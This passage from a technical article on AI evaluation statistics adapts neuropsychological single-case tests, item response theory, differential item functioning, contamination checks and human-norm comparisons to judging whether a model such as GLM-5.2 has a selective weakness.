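| FrontierScience | 1.07 | 1.42 | −0.35 |

GLM-5.2's shortfall is 1.02 log-odds units larger on software than on science. Its odds of success on PortBench are therefore a little over a third of what they would be if its software shortfall were the same as its science shortfall. The standard errors of the scores imply a standard error of about 0.28 for this difference, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5 to 1.6, so the choice of items is unlikely to explain the difference.

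But the reference models also differ from each other. The PortBench score minus the FrontierScience score, in log odds, is −0.19 for Mythos Preview, −0.92 for Opus 4.8 and −0.06 for GPT-5.5, with an SD of 0.46. Comparing GLM-5.2 with these three models using the unstandardised difference test gives t = −1.90 on two degrees of freedom and a one-tailed p-value of about 0.10. GLM-5.2's profile clearly differs from the average of the three, but three models are too few to establish that it is abnormal.

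Most mixed models in AI evaluation address only the first of these questions. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) shows that a single mixed model reproduces Miller's paired and clustered results for two AI models and extends them to any number. The paper applies this method to six AI models and 1,497 questions from 14 subjects. It treats the questions as random draws and the AI models as fixed, so its conclusions apply only to those six. To judge whether an AI model is unusual, an analyst must also treat the model-by-category effects as draws from a population and estimate their spread.

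### Shrinking extreme category effects

Once the analyst has an estimate of that spread, the model can correct for noise in the individual effects. This is *partial pooling*. If an observed effect has standard error $SE$ and true effects vary between models with an SD of $\tau$, the corrected estimate is

$$w_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + SE^2}\,w_{\text{observed}}$$

The correction, called shrinkage, pulls every estimated effect towards zero and moves the noisiest estimates most. A model's worst category is often worst partly by chance, so shrinkage reduces the false alarms that come from searching many categories.

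The result depends heavily on $\tau$. The references' SD of 0.46 is the obvious estimate of $\tau$ for the software-science difference, but it comes from only three models, so its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.9. Noise from the items also contributes to the 0.46, so the true value may be lower. The next table applies the formula to GLM-5.2's observed effect of −1.02.

| Assumed spread between models ($\tau$) | Share of the observed effect retained | Corrected effect |
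|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11% | −0.11 |
| 0.24 | 42% | −0.42 |
| 0.46 | 73% | −0.74 |
| 2.9 | 99% | −1.01 |

The UK's AISI has published software for partial pooling in AI evaluation. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) uses Bayesian models with several levels, in which items belong to benchmarks and benchmarks to domains. One example compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on two coding benchmarks and two reasoning benchmarks. GPT-4o led on DS-1000, a coding test, with a 95% interval of 47–53% against Claude's 34–40%, and on BoolQ, a reasoning test, with 80–83% against 75–78%.

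The researchers conclude that the difference on BoolQ is smaller, which is true on both scales but much less clear in log odds (about 0.3 against 0.5) than in percentage points (5 against 13). The two gaps are in different domains, so they don't suggest that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a special weakness in coding as a whole.

The example is awkward for finding selective weaknesses because it gives each model its own domain effects and has no shared term for how hard coding is for all models. A low coding effect for Claude 3.5 Sonnet could therefore reflect hard benchmarks, a special weakness, or both, and the analyst has to compare the two models afterwards to separate them.

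The result also depends on the priors. For the spread at each level, the example uses a prior that places about 95% of its weight on values below 0.2. Each benchmark had between 257 and 3,498 questions, which was enough data to override this prior. With a few dozen agent tasks, the same prior could shrink the estimate of a real weakness almost to zero, as the first row of the table shows. The *HiBayES* paper argues that stating priors openly lets other researchers challenge them, and evaluators with little data should challenge this one.

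Luettgau and colleagues also propose concluding that two models are equally good when one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. This rule can easily mislead when samples are small. A model tested on ten items may have an interval from 30% to 80%, which would contain the interval of almost any mediocre model. A shortage of data would then count as evidence of equal ability. It is safer to decide in advance how large a difference would matter and check whether the interval for the difference excludes it.

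### Predicting each item from overall ability

*Item response theory*, which educational testers developed for exams, uses the same ingredients. Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, recommend it because an average score ignores both the randomness of a model's answers and the differences between items. The simplest version, the *one-parameter model*, predicts success from a single ability and a single difficulty:

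$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - b_j)}}$$

A model whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. The formula that gives this chance has no term for a weakness in one category, so the weakness appears in the *residuals*, the differences between the actual and predicted results.

Suppose a software test has 40 items, and a reference model has an 80% chance on the harder half and a 94% chance on the easier half. It should solve about 35. The tested model does worse on science, and from its science results the analyst estimates that it has a 50% chance on the harder software items and an 80% chance on the easier ones. It should solve

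$$20 \times 0.5 + 20 \times 0.8 = 26$$

The model actually solves 18, which is 17 fewer than the reference. Lower overall ability explains about nine of those 17, and the other eight are the residual. The variance of the number solved is the sum of $P(1-P)$ over the items, which is 8.2 here, so the SD is 2.9 and the residual is 2.8 SDs below zero.

This calculation treats the abilities and difficulties as known, which overstates the evidence. It estimates ability from the science items only. If the software items had been included, the weakness itself would have lowered the ability estimate. Under the one-parameter model, the residuals would then have added up to zero, and some of the software weakness would have looked like strength in science.

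A large residual does not prove that a model is unusual. No set of real benchmarks measures exactly one ability, so with enough items almost every model will have significant residuals somewhere. To test whether a model's software residual is unusual, the evaluator can compute the same residual for every reference model and apply the modified t-test to the residuals as if they were ordinary scores.

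The method also needs many models to estimate item difficulties. With three reference models, the number that solve an item can only be zero, one, two or three. Under the one-parameter model, the most likely difficulty is minus infinity for an item that all three solve and plus infinity for an item that none solve. Evaluators can use priors to keep the estimates finite, but the estimates then depend largely on those priors.

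### When one benchmark separates models more sharply

In the one-parameter model, a given difference in ability has the same effect on every item. Real items differ in *discrimination*, meaning how sharply they separate strong models from weak ones. The *two-parameter model* replaces $\theta_i - b_j$ with $a_j(\theta_i - b_j)$, where $a_j$ is the item's discrimination. If software items have twice the discrimination of science items, a generally weaker model will fall twice as far behind in log odds on software as on science. A one-parameter analysis would wrongly show this as a special weakness in software.

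Opus 4.8 trails the average of the other two references by 0.89 units of log odds on PortBench but by only 0.10 on FrontierScience, so PortBench separates even the American models more sharply. If that is a property of the benchmark, a generally weaker model such as GLM-5.2 should also fall further behind on PortBench, and its extra shortfall of 1.02 units could reflect lower ability overall rather than a special weakness.

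It is also possible that Opus 4.8 has a software weakness of its own. Three references can't separate these possibilities, because each would produce the same averages, but a larger sample could. If PortBench is simply more discriminating, its scores should spread out steadily as overall ability rises, and weaker models from many developers should show the same pattern as GLM-5.2.

### Items that are harder for one group

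Exam designers face a similar problem when one group of students does worse on a question. The group may be less able overall, or the question may put it at a special disadvantage. For example, a mathematics question with complicated wording may be harder for students still learning the language than for native speakers of equal mathematical ability. This kind of disadvantage is called *differential item functioning* (DIF), and statistical tests for it compare people from different groups who have the same overall ability.

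Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, used these tests to compare chatbots with students on two sets of questions. One was a 22-question chemistry test that 931 high school students had answered, and the other was the 40-question quantitative section of a university entrance exam, with more than 4,800 respondents. Six chatbots answered each set 20 times. They were an older and a newer model from each of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-4o and GPT-5.2.

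For each item, the researchers measured ability by the *rest score*, the number of correct answers on all the other items. They then applied two methods. The *Mantel-Haenszel* method sorts test-takers into bands with similar rest scores, compares the odds of success for chatbots and humans within each band, and combines the results into one odds ratio. The second method fits a logistic regression:

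$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 R + \beta_2 G + \beta_3 (R \times G)$$

$R$ is the rest score, and $G$ is 1 for chatbots and 0 for humans. If $\beta_2$ is not zero, the item favours one group over the other at the same ability. If $\beta_3$ is not zero, the size or even the direction of the advantage changes with ability. The team flagged an item only if the result was significant and the group terms improved the fit by at least a set amount.

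The regression method flagged ten items on each test. The table shows four of the chemistry items, all of which remained flagged after the checks described below.

| Chemistry item | Students correct | Chatbots correct | Advantage at equal ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12: what happens to salt when it dissolves | 56.3% | 86.5% | Chatbots |
| 16: tracking a solution through several changes | 42.9% | 91.7% | Chatbots |
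| 6: reading a diagram or symbols for a solution | 91.8% | 47.9% | Students |
| 14: calculating a mass from a gas volume in several steps | 82.7% | 45.8% | Students |

Two chemistry experts reviewed the flagged items and concluded that chatbots did well on problems that followed formal rules, and that they avoided misconceptions that many students have. Chatbots did worse on items that required interpreting images or subtle wording, or doing long calculations. The experts knew which group each item favoured before they explained why, and they did not review the unflagged items for comparison, so their explanations are hypotheses to test on new items.

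To check for false positives, the researchers replaced the chatbots with random groups of students and repeated the analysis 50 times. Any item flagged in these *placebo* runs was a false positive. The regression method flagged no items on the entrance exam, but it flagged three chemistry items in more than 10% of the runs. All three had a correlation below 0.12 with the rest of the test, so the researchers recommend using only items with a correlation of at least 0.2.

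The Mantel-Haenszel method flagged far more items than the regression, 17 in chemistry and 29 on the entrance exam, and produced many more false flags in the placebo runs. It flagged all 20 items that the regression flagged, but reported the opposite advantage for every one. On chemistry item 6, it reported an advantage for chatbots over equally able students, although students scored 44 points higher on that item and chatbots averaged about 5 points higher on the whole test. The most likely explanation is that the Mantel-Haenszel directions were accidentally reversed. A placebo test would not reveal this error, because it counts false flags regardless of direction.

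The small number of chatbots is a more serious problem for the regression results. The analysis pools 120 attempts by six models as if each came from a separate test-taker. If GPT-4o misreads the same diagram 20 times, the analysis counts 20 separate failures, although they all reflect one weakness in one model. The p-values therefore exaggerate the evidence about chatbots in general. The placebo runs can't correct for this because they use different students, whose answers are much less alike than one model's answers across repeated runs.

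The team acknowledges that both tests probably measure several abilities, so a single rest score is an imperfect match. DIF is also relative to the rest of the test. If most of the other questions depend on formal rules, chatbots will have high rest scores, and diagram questions will look especially hard for them. On a test made mostly of diagrams, the rule-based questions would look especially easy.

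An evaluator assessing a single model has only that model's answers to each item, and rerunning it does not create a group of models. The practical approach is to combine the items in a category and check whether the model solves fewer of them than other models with the same score on the remaining items.

### Predicting a category score from overall ability

When only average scores are available, the Bayesian tests with covariates can make a similar comparison. With a measure of overall ability as the covariate, they test whether a model's software score is abnormally low for a model of that ability. The ability measure should exclude the software items, as the rest score does.

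For a single category and a single covariate with the usual vague prior, the result matches an ordinary regression prediction. The analyst fits a line through the references and computes

$$t_{n-2} = \frac{y^* - \hat{y}}{s_{\text{res}}\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{n} + \frac{(x^* - \bar{x})^2}{\sum (x - \bar{x})^2}}}$$

where $x^*$ is the case's ability score, $\hat{y}$ is the category score that the line predicts for it, and $s_{\text{res}}$ is the SD of the references around the line. The last term under the root grows as the case moves away from the average reference, because a small error in the line's slope matters more at a distance. Rittmo and McIntosh advise that the references should ideally have covariate values on both sides of the case's, so that the analyst doesn't have to extrapolate.

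GLM-5.2 breaks this rule. Using FrontierScience as a stand-in for overall ability, the calculation for PortBench is:

1. The references score between 79.0% and 83.0% on FrontierScience, while GLM-5.2 scores 74.5%, so the line has to extend well below all of them.
2. The line falls by 2.4 points on PortBench for each point on FrontierScience. It predicts 58.7% for GLM-5.2.
3. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, so its shortfall is 17 points instead of 31.
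4. The references' SD around the line is 13.2 points, and the full denominator is 29.8 points. Extrapolation accounts for about three quarters of its squared value.
5. The result is t = −0.57 on one degree of freedom, with a one-tailed p-value of 0.34.

The adjustment removes almost half of the shortfall, but the fitted line is too uncertain to be of much use. Its slope has a standard error of 4.3, so the true slope could easily be zero or negative. The references' FrontierScience scores are also noisy, which tends to flatten the line. A flatter line predicts too high a score for a weak model, which can make a general weakness look like a special one.

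More references help a great deal. With 28 references and a correlation of 0.8 between overall and category scores, a model 2 SDs below average in overall ability has a significant special weakness if its category score is at least 1.1 SDs below the prediction. For a model 8 SDs below average, the required gap rises to 1.9 SDs. That figure also assumes that the relationship stays linear that far below average, where there are no references to confirm it.

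### The same logic for scores that are too high

A model can also do much better on a benchmark than its general ability predicts. One cause is *contamination*, in which the benchmark's questions, or something close to them, were in the training data. Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, define contamination by this effect. A model is contaminated if its score is inflated compared with its score on a similar reference benchmark, whatever the cause. Their test works in four steps:

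1. Choose a reference benchmark. It can be a reworded version of the original, a set of new questions of the same kind, or a different benchmark for the same task.
2. Run a set of reference models on both benchmarks, and add an imaginary model that guesses at random.
3. Match the scores by rank, so that the lowest score on one benchmark corresponds to the lowest on the other, and draw a smooth curve through the matched scores. The curve converts a score on the reference benchmark into an expected score on the original.
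4. Subtract the tested model's expected score from its actual score, and estimate the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling both the reference models and the questions.

In one illustration, a model scores 60% on the reference benchmark. The curve predicts a score of 37% on the harder, original benchmark, but the model scores 72%, an excess of 35 points with a p-value of 0.01%.

Dekoninck and colleagues used 20 reference models and checked the method on models they deliberately contaminated. It detected 98% of the models whose inflated scores did not carry over to new questions of the same kind, while the best earlier method detected 71%. For models whose scores did not carry over to reworded questions, the figures were 89% and 85%.

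An evaluator could reverse the method to look for selective weaknesses, using a science benchmark as the reference to predict the software score and then checking whether the actual score falls far short. The random guesser would help because it anchors the bottom of the curve, which reduces the need to extrapolate for weak models.

But matching by rank ignores how closely science and software scores are correlated. It pairs the third-best science score with the third-best software score, even if they belong to different models, so the curve would be the same whether the scores were closely related or unrelated. This use would need the correlation because, as the difference tests show, it determines how large a gap is normal.

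Resampling the reference models does not solve this, because it measures how uncertain the curve is, not how far ordinary models lie from it. With enough models and questions, the curve becomes so precise that even a small departure from it is statistically significant, and about half of all ordinary models will be below it. The one-sample t-test has the same problem when researchers use it to compare a patient with controls.

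The fault matters little when the reference benchmark is a reworded copy of the original, because an uncontaminated model should score almost the same on both after the correction for difficulty. It matters more with two separate benchmarks for the same task, and Dekoninck and colleagues warn that such results need more careful interpretation. Between science and software, large departures from the curve may be common. *ConStat* lets the user test whether the excess is above a chosen minimum instead of above zero. An evaluator looking for a selective weakness could base that minimum on how far the reference models depart from the curve, for example by using the shortfall that only 5% of them exceed.

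## What have comparisons with human norms found?

Three reference models are too few to show that any of GLM-5.2's scores is abnormal, but psychologists have already given their standard tests to many healthy adults. The mean and SD of those adults' scores are the test's *norms*. If a model takes the same test, an evaluator can check how many SDs its score falls below the mean, as a clinician would for a patient.

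### Three vision models take 51 tests

Gene Tangtartharakul and Katherine Storrs of the University of Auckland compared GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro with human norms. All three are *vision-language models*, which take images as well as text. They ran the tests between August and November 2024, and the developers have since released much stronger models, so the scores are out of date.

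The researchers used 51 tests with 1,586 images in total. Of these tests, 29 came from clinical batteries and 22 from a toolbox based on well-known experiments in the psychology of vision. They sorted the tests into three levels after informally consulting 11 other vision scientists:

- Seven *low-level* tests involve comparing simple features, such as the lengths of two lines or the positions of the gaps in two circles.
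- The 27 *mid-level* tests involve organising parts into shapes, for example finding a figure hidden in a larger drawing or naming letters that overlap.
- The 17 *high-level* tests involve recognising things, such as naming an object from its outline or matching faces.

Published norms existed for 24 tests. For the other 27, the researchers recruited 60 adults online and excluded a few who failed attention checks or ignored the instructions. They counted a score more than 2 standard deviations (SDs) below the human mean as a clinically significant deficit, and a score more than 2 SDs above it as superhuman. One test had no published SD, so the comparison covered 50 tests.

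| Model | Deficits (of 50 tests) | Superhuman scores (of 50) | Tests with accuracy below random guessing (of 51) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18 | 1 | 5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 16 | 2 | 4 |

On average, the models did slightly better than people on high-level tests and much worse on tests at the other two levels. They easily named objects from plain outlines and silhouettes but had trouble judging whether two lines were the same length.

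The study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, according to the University of Auckland's *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study* (2026). Storrs says there that a person with these scores would probably be diagnosed with visual form agnosia, difficulty interpreting shapes. But people with that condition usually have trouble recognising objects too. She knows of case reports of patients who recognise objects but struggle with simple shapes, and calls this "an incredibly rare pattern of deficits in a human".

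### Could chance produce 16 deficits?

The 2-SD rule uses z-scores, so it treats the norms as exact. If they were exact and scores followed a normal distribution, 2.3% of healthy adults would fall below the cut-off on any one test, and a healthy adult would have an average of 1.1 deficits in 50 tests. That average would rise to 1.3 if each norm came from 50 people, and to only 2.2 if each came from ten, so small norm samples can't explain 16 to 18 deficits.

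Norms close to 100% are a bigger problem, especially on short tests. Eleven of the tests, all from one clinical battery, had only five trials each. If healthy people get each trial right 98% of the time, their mean score is 98% with an SD of 6.3 points, which puts the cut-off at about 85%. One mistake lowers a score to 80%, which is below the cut-off, and nearly 10% of healthy people would make at least one. If all 50 tests had a false positive rate that high, an ordinary adult would have about five deficits. The models had more than three times as many, so they did not perform like healthy adults.

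It is less certain which individual deficits are real, because each model answered each trial once, and a model with a true success rate of 80% will get three or fewer of five trials right 26% of the time.

The superhuman scores are much weaker evidence. If scores are normally distributed, an ordinary adult should also score more than 2 SDs *above* the mean on about one test in 50, and the models did so on one or two. Such scores are also harder to get on tests where the human average is close to 100%.

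At least five of the tests also have no right answer in the usual sense, and a model earns a point by making the choice people typically make. In one, the model sees one shape partly covering another and picks which of two pictures is more similar to what it saw. One picture shows the two complete shapes apart, and in the other the covered shape has a notch where the cover was. People tend to choose the complete shapes. All three models scored below chance, so they mostly chose the notched version. This shows that the models judge similarity differently from people, but calling the difference a "deficit" is questionable.

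The p-value in a single-case test is used to judge whether a person's score is consistent with the healthy population. This makes sense for a patient, who belonged to that population before the injury. GPT-4o is already known to be outside it, so the more useful result for a model is the estimated share of healthy adults who would score lower, which the modified t-test also gives.

### Is the gap between levels a dissociation?

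The researchers tested the differences between levels with a *permutation test*:

1. Express each score relative to human accuracy, so that zero means equal to people, and average the three models.
2. Calculate the difference between the average for one group of tests and the average for another.
3. Shuffle the group labels among the tests 10,000 times and recalculate the difference each time.
4. Find how often a shuffled difference is as large as the real one.

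Relative to people, the models did worse on low-level and mid-level tests than on high-level tests, by 0.39 (p = 0.003) and 0.32 (p < 0.001) respectively. Low-level and mid-level scores did not differ significantly. Among nine finer categories, the largest significant gap was 0.70, between plain object recognition and tests with overlapping or partly hidden shapes.

These results show that the models' weakness extends across many tests of the same kind. They do not establish a dissociation in the neuropsychological sense, because the calculation uses only the human mean, not the variation between people. A healthy person who scored 5 points above average on every naming test and 5 points below average on every line test would also get a tiny p-value, even if that profile were common.

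A dissociation test requires knowing how much the gap between levels varies among healthy people. Most of the low-level norms came from published batteries taken by other people, so the correlation between those tests and the recognition tests is unknown. But at least 45 of the online participants provided usable data on all 27 new tests, which covered both the mid and high levels. The researchers could calculate each participant's gap between these two levels and see how far the models' gaps fall outside the human range.

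With 45 people and a correlation of 0.5 between two categories, a gap must be about 1.7 SDs to reach a one-tailed p-value of 0.05 on the revised standardised difference test. If the categories were uncorrelated, it would have to be 2.4 SDs. If a model scored more than 2 SDs below average on a mid-level test and average at naming objects, the gap would be significant in the first case but might not be in the second. Many of the models' gaps would probably be significant, but the published analysis doesn't test them.

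Averaging the models is reasonable for describing what they share, because their scores across the 51 tests had correlations above 0.79 with each other.

The researchers also acknowledge that the level of a test was confounded with its format. Many of the high-level tests were naming tasks, and the models were better at naming in general. The best evidence that format isn't the whole explanation comes from tests with letters and simple shapes. The models matched people at naming three letters side by side, but their accuracy fell considerably when the letters overlapped. The task and the answers were the same, so the overlap must have caused the drop.

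### Have newer models caught up?

No one appears to have published a rerun of all 51 tests on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest recent work, *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026), used a different set of tests and compared 45 models with published data from perception experiments. One task was to identify an object from its filled silhouette, choosing among 16 categories, and 34 of the models were more accurate at it than the ten human observers.

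The 2024 models were already good at silhouettes, so this result does not show whether newer models can compare line lengths. Beating the average of ten people is also a low bar, because about half of all people would.

Athreya and Malladi also checked whether the models made mistakes on the same images as people, using *error consistency*:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

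Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often the model and a person are both right or both wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often this would happen if their mistakes were unrelated. If a model is right 90% of the time and people are right 75% of the time, the expected agreement is 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 70%. An observed agreement of 76% would then give κ = 0.2. Only four of the 34 models agreed with people as closely as people agreed with each other, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest agreement. So a model can have a normal score on a human test but tend to get different items wrong than people do.

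Comparisons with people can go out of date within weeks. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) tested 14 models in June 2026 on telling real portraits from AI-generated ones, then five newly released models about four weeks later. Two of the new models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, were the first to beat the average young adult.

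### Does the test measure the same ability in a model?

Clinical tests make assumptions about people that may not hold for models. Sicilia, Gates and Alikhani (2023) encountered one such assumption in *How Old is GPT?*, an early attempt to use clinical norms. They gave InstructGPT, an early OpenAI language model, parts of CELF-5, an exam for diagnosing language disorders in children. A licensed speech-language pathologist analysed the answers, and the team converted each score to the age at which it is typical. InstructGPT picked out related words about as well as a 6-year-old but repeated sentences better than a typical 21-year-old.

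In the word test, examiners stop after four wrong answers in a row, because the questions get harder for children and a child who has failed four will probably fail the rest. Different questions may be hard for a model, so Sicilia and colleagues also scored a version without the stopping rule. Another weakness of age equivalents is that they show which age group has a similar average, but not how many children in that group score lower.

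In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2026) make the more general objection that a model may fail a test for some other reason even when it has the ability the test is meant to measure. They call ignoring this possibility *auxiliary oversight* and describe three such causes of failure.

The first cause is an extra demand in the task. Researchers can test a model's grammar by asking it which of two sentences is better, or by comparing the probabilities it assigns to them. Models often do better on the probability comparison, because answering the question also requires an explicit judgement about language. The second cause is a limit on processing. Many models solve problems when they can write out intermediate steps but fail when they have to answer at once. The third cause is interference inside the model. Small networks trained on arithmetic can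 develop a correct general method while memorised answers still disrupt their output.

A low score on a neuropsychological test can have several causes. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used a card-sorting test in which the test-taker has to discover an unstated rule and notice when it changes. On the easy version, GPT-5 completed six rules with 83% accuracy, while Grok 4.1 Fast completed an average of one with 43% accuracy. A patient with Grok's result might have trouble switching between rules. The model might have that trouble too, or it might have lost track of earlier cards or reasoned too little before each answer.

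Several causes of this kind are possible in the vision study. In the line-length tests, the models received each line as a separate image, while people in the online experiment saw the two lines side by side. The published instructions to the models for all 11 five-trial tests describe the target drawing as embedded in one of the options, which is true of only one or two of those tests. If the models received that wording, it may have caused some of their failures. The researchers also note that a model could compare line lengths by writing code to measure them.

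The objection can become an excuse for any failure, so an evaluator should require evidence for it. Millière and Rathkopf count something as an auxiliary demand only if it both lowers performance and is conceptually separate from the ability being tested. For example, an evaluator could put both lines in one image. If the deficit disappeared, the original test was measuring comparison across images, and if it remained, that explanation would be ruled out. Sicilia and colleagues similarly tested more than 70 variations of prompts and settings and found no significant effect on InstructGPT's performance.

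### People who could look back at the sentence

The conditions also matter for the human scores. In *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning*, people answered short comprehension questions with about 90% accuracy, much more accurately than seven language models. One question was whether Mary was kissed, after a text in which she kissed Cleo and Alice. The expected answer is no, because the text doesn't mention anyone kissing her.

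Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues (2025) suspected that people had done so well by looking back at the text. In *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans*, they gave the same items to 120 people. Half saw the statement and question together, and half saw the question only after the statement had disappeared.

| Test-taker | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People who could reread | 85.2% |
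| People who could not reread | 73.0% |
| Falcon-180B-Chat | 76% |
| GPT-4 | 81% |
| OpenAI's o1 | 100% |

Goldberg and colleagues argue that reading once is the more natural test of comprehension, since people mostly reread when they have failed to understand. By that standard, all three models beat the average person. They also found that people and the weaker models both tended to make mistakes about actions that are often mutual, such as kissing and hugging. When they rescored the models' longer answers from the original study, they judged 25% of the original scores wrong or ungenerous.

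But a model still has access to the whole statement while it answers the question, so the people who could reread it are arguably the closer comparison. They outscored GPT-4 by 4 points and Falcon by 9. Whether those two models look better or worse than the average person therefore depends on whether people could reread, while o1 leads in both conditions.

Neither condition shows a deficit. If we treat the experiment as a simple comparison of two groups of 60, its reported t-value implies that individual scores had an SD of roughly 12 points. GPT-4 would then be about 0.4 SDs below the people who could reread, and Falcon about 0.8. Allowing people to reread moved the human average by a whole SD, which is more than either model's distance from the average of those who could reread.

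The original study also compared its best model, ChatGPT-4, with the best people. It concluded that even this model was significantly worse than they were, because 51 participants had perfect scores and ChatGPT-4 did not. Even if this is true, it is not evidence of a deficit, because most healthy adults are also worse than the best ones.

The argument has continued, with each side accusing the other of unequal standards. The published version, *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well or better than humans* (2026), attributes the models' apparent deficits to task design, scoring and assumptions about people. In a related dispute over judging whether sentences are grammatical, Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024) object in *Reply to Hu et al* that applying different standards to people and models overestimates the models. Evaluators who use a model's internal probabilities, for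 instance, give it a test that people cannot take.

*Language in Vivo vs. in Silico* (2024) found that ChatGPT-4 was more accurate than people overall but less accurate on ungrammatical sentences. This could reflect a selective weakness or a tendency to say "yes", which earlier models had shown strongly. A model with that tendency will do well on grammatical sentences and badly on ungrammatical ones even if it has no special difficulty with either.

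### What a useful human baseline requires

Current guidance is to plan the size of the human sample instead of taking whoever is available. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, recommends using a power calculation to choose the number of participants. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) calls for evaluators to report the smallest effect their sample could detect, which analyses they planned in advance, and how they handled multiple comparisons.

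Human reference samples vary widely. *AwarenessBench* (2026) used three groups of 12: high-school students, PhD students and IT engineers. With 12 people, the modified t-test detects a true score 2 SDs below the human mean only a little over 60% of the time. Pooling all 36 would enlarge the sample but mix three populations, so the result would depend on how many people the researchers recruited from each.

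*PICon* (2026), which tests how consistently AI agents play a human character, recruited participants in five waves and stopped at 63, when the averages seemed stable. It checked this by testing each enlarged sample against the previous one. The two samples contain mostly the same people, so this test almost never finds a difference. The average score of the last ten participants would have had to differ from that of the first 53 by more than 2 SDs to produce p < 0.05. A better stopping rule would be a target width for the confidence interval, set in advance.

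Whom to recruit depends on the claim. For general cognitive abilities, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework for comparing AI systems with people. Google's summary, also titled *Measuring progress toward AGI*, recommends recruiting a demographically representative sample of adults and placing each system within the distribution of human scores. For specialist tasks, the *STREAM* standard requires reports to state the experts' fields, their qualifications and how they were recruited, including anything likely to bias the sample. *PICon* relied on participants to recruit people they knew, and acknowledges that this limits how representative its sample is.

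*GAIN* (2026), a test of workplace decisions, gave people the same instructions as the models, except that people chose their answers with buttons. This removes one source of unfairness, but identical instructions can still place unequal demands on people and models. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study in which people outperformed models on complicated nested sentences after receiving training and feedback that the models did not get. The models did as well as people or better when another researcher gave them a few worked examples.

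Evaluators also need each person's results on every category. *GAIN* collected 8,400 human decisions, seven for each of its 1,200 scenarios. That is plenty for estimating the average, but evaluators can't tell how much individuals differ unless each person answers many scenarios. To test for a dissociation, the same people must take the tests in both categories, under the same rules about time, rereading and tools.

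## Does a selective weakness reveal separate mechanisms inside a model?

A dissociation is a pattern in test scores, but researchers often want to conclude from it that the two abilities tested depend on separate mechanisms, so that one can fail while the other still works. If GLM-5.2 had a proven dissociation between software and science, the same reasoning would suggest that models use one mechanism to write programs and another to answer science questions.

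### From two scores to two mechanisms

The inference to separate mechanisms usually starts from a double dissociation, in which some patients are selectively worse at task X and others at task Y. If damage to a single mechanism always hurt X more than Y, no patient could be selectively worse at Y, so finding both kinds of patient seems to require at least two mechanisms.

But a shared mechanism need not always hurt the same task more. Suppose success on each task depends on $R$, the share of one mechanism that still works:

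$$\text{success} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R - 0.5)/w}}$$

With $w = 0.05$ for X and $w = 0.2$ for Y, X collapses when about half of the mechanism is gone, while Y declines gradually.

| Share still working | Success on X | Success on Y |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 92% |
| 60% | 88% | 62% |
| 40% | 12% | 38% |

A patient with mild damage loses 12 points on X and 30 on Y, and a patient with severe damage loses 88 points on X and 55 on Y. The two patients appear to show a double dissociation, but they differ only in how much of the same mechanism they have lost. Comparing patients with similar overall damage helps avoid mistaking a difference in severity for evidence of separate mechanisms.

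Damage can produce deficits in opposite directions even in a network with no separate modules for the two abilities. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (Roll, Kries and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1993 study in which Plaut and Shallice found this by applying graded damage to small artificial neural networks.

An invented network of 1,000 units shows how this can happen. Every unit contributes to both tasks, X and Y, adding an average of 0.1 percentage points to each score, with an SD of 0.05. The size of a unit's contribution to X is unrelated to the size of its contribution to Y. Removing 100 random units lowers each score by about 10 points, and the two losses usually differ by less than a point. Removing the 100 units whose contribution to X most exceeds their contribution to Y lowers the X score by 16 points and the Y score by 4. Removing the 100 units with the largest difference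 in favour of Y has the reverse effect. A researcher who compared only those last two removals would find a double dissociation, even though every unit contributes to both tasks.

### Random removals as a reference sample

Researchers can choose which components of a model to disable, though they can't choose where a stroke damages a patient's brain. After this deliberate damage, called a *lesion*, they test the model again. They can then restore the model and repeat the test with random lesions of equal size. The random lesions form the reference sample, and the chosen lesion is the case. If the chosen lesion hurts performance on one task far more than the random ones do, the disabled components probably matter especially for that task.

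As in the study of vision models, a permutation test can measure how surprising the difference is. Suppose the chosen components are no more special than random ones. The chosen removal is then equally likely to take any rank among all $m+1$ removals, where $m$ is the number of random ones. If $b$ random removals have an effect at least as large as the chosen one, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1+b}{m+1}$$

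With $m$ random removals, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(m+1)$, which occurs when the chosen removal has the largest effect. Three random removals therefore can't give a p-value below 0.25, however large the effect. Reaching 0.05 takes at least 19, and reaching 0.01 takes at least 99. A researcher who tests seven components at the 0.05 level with a Bonferroni correction needs at least 139 random removals for each. The modified t-test can give a much smaller p-value from three random removals, but only by assuming that their effects follow a normal distribution.

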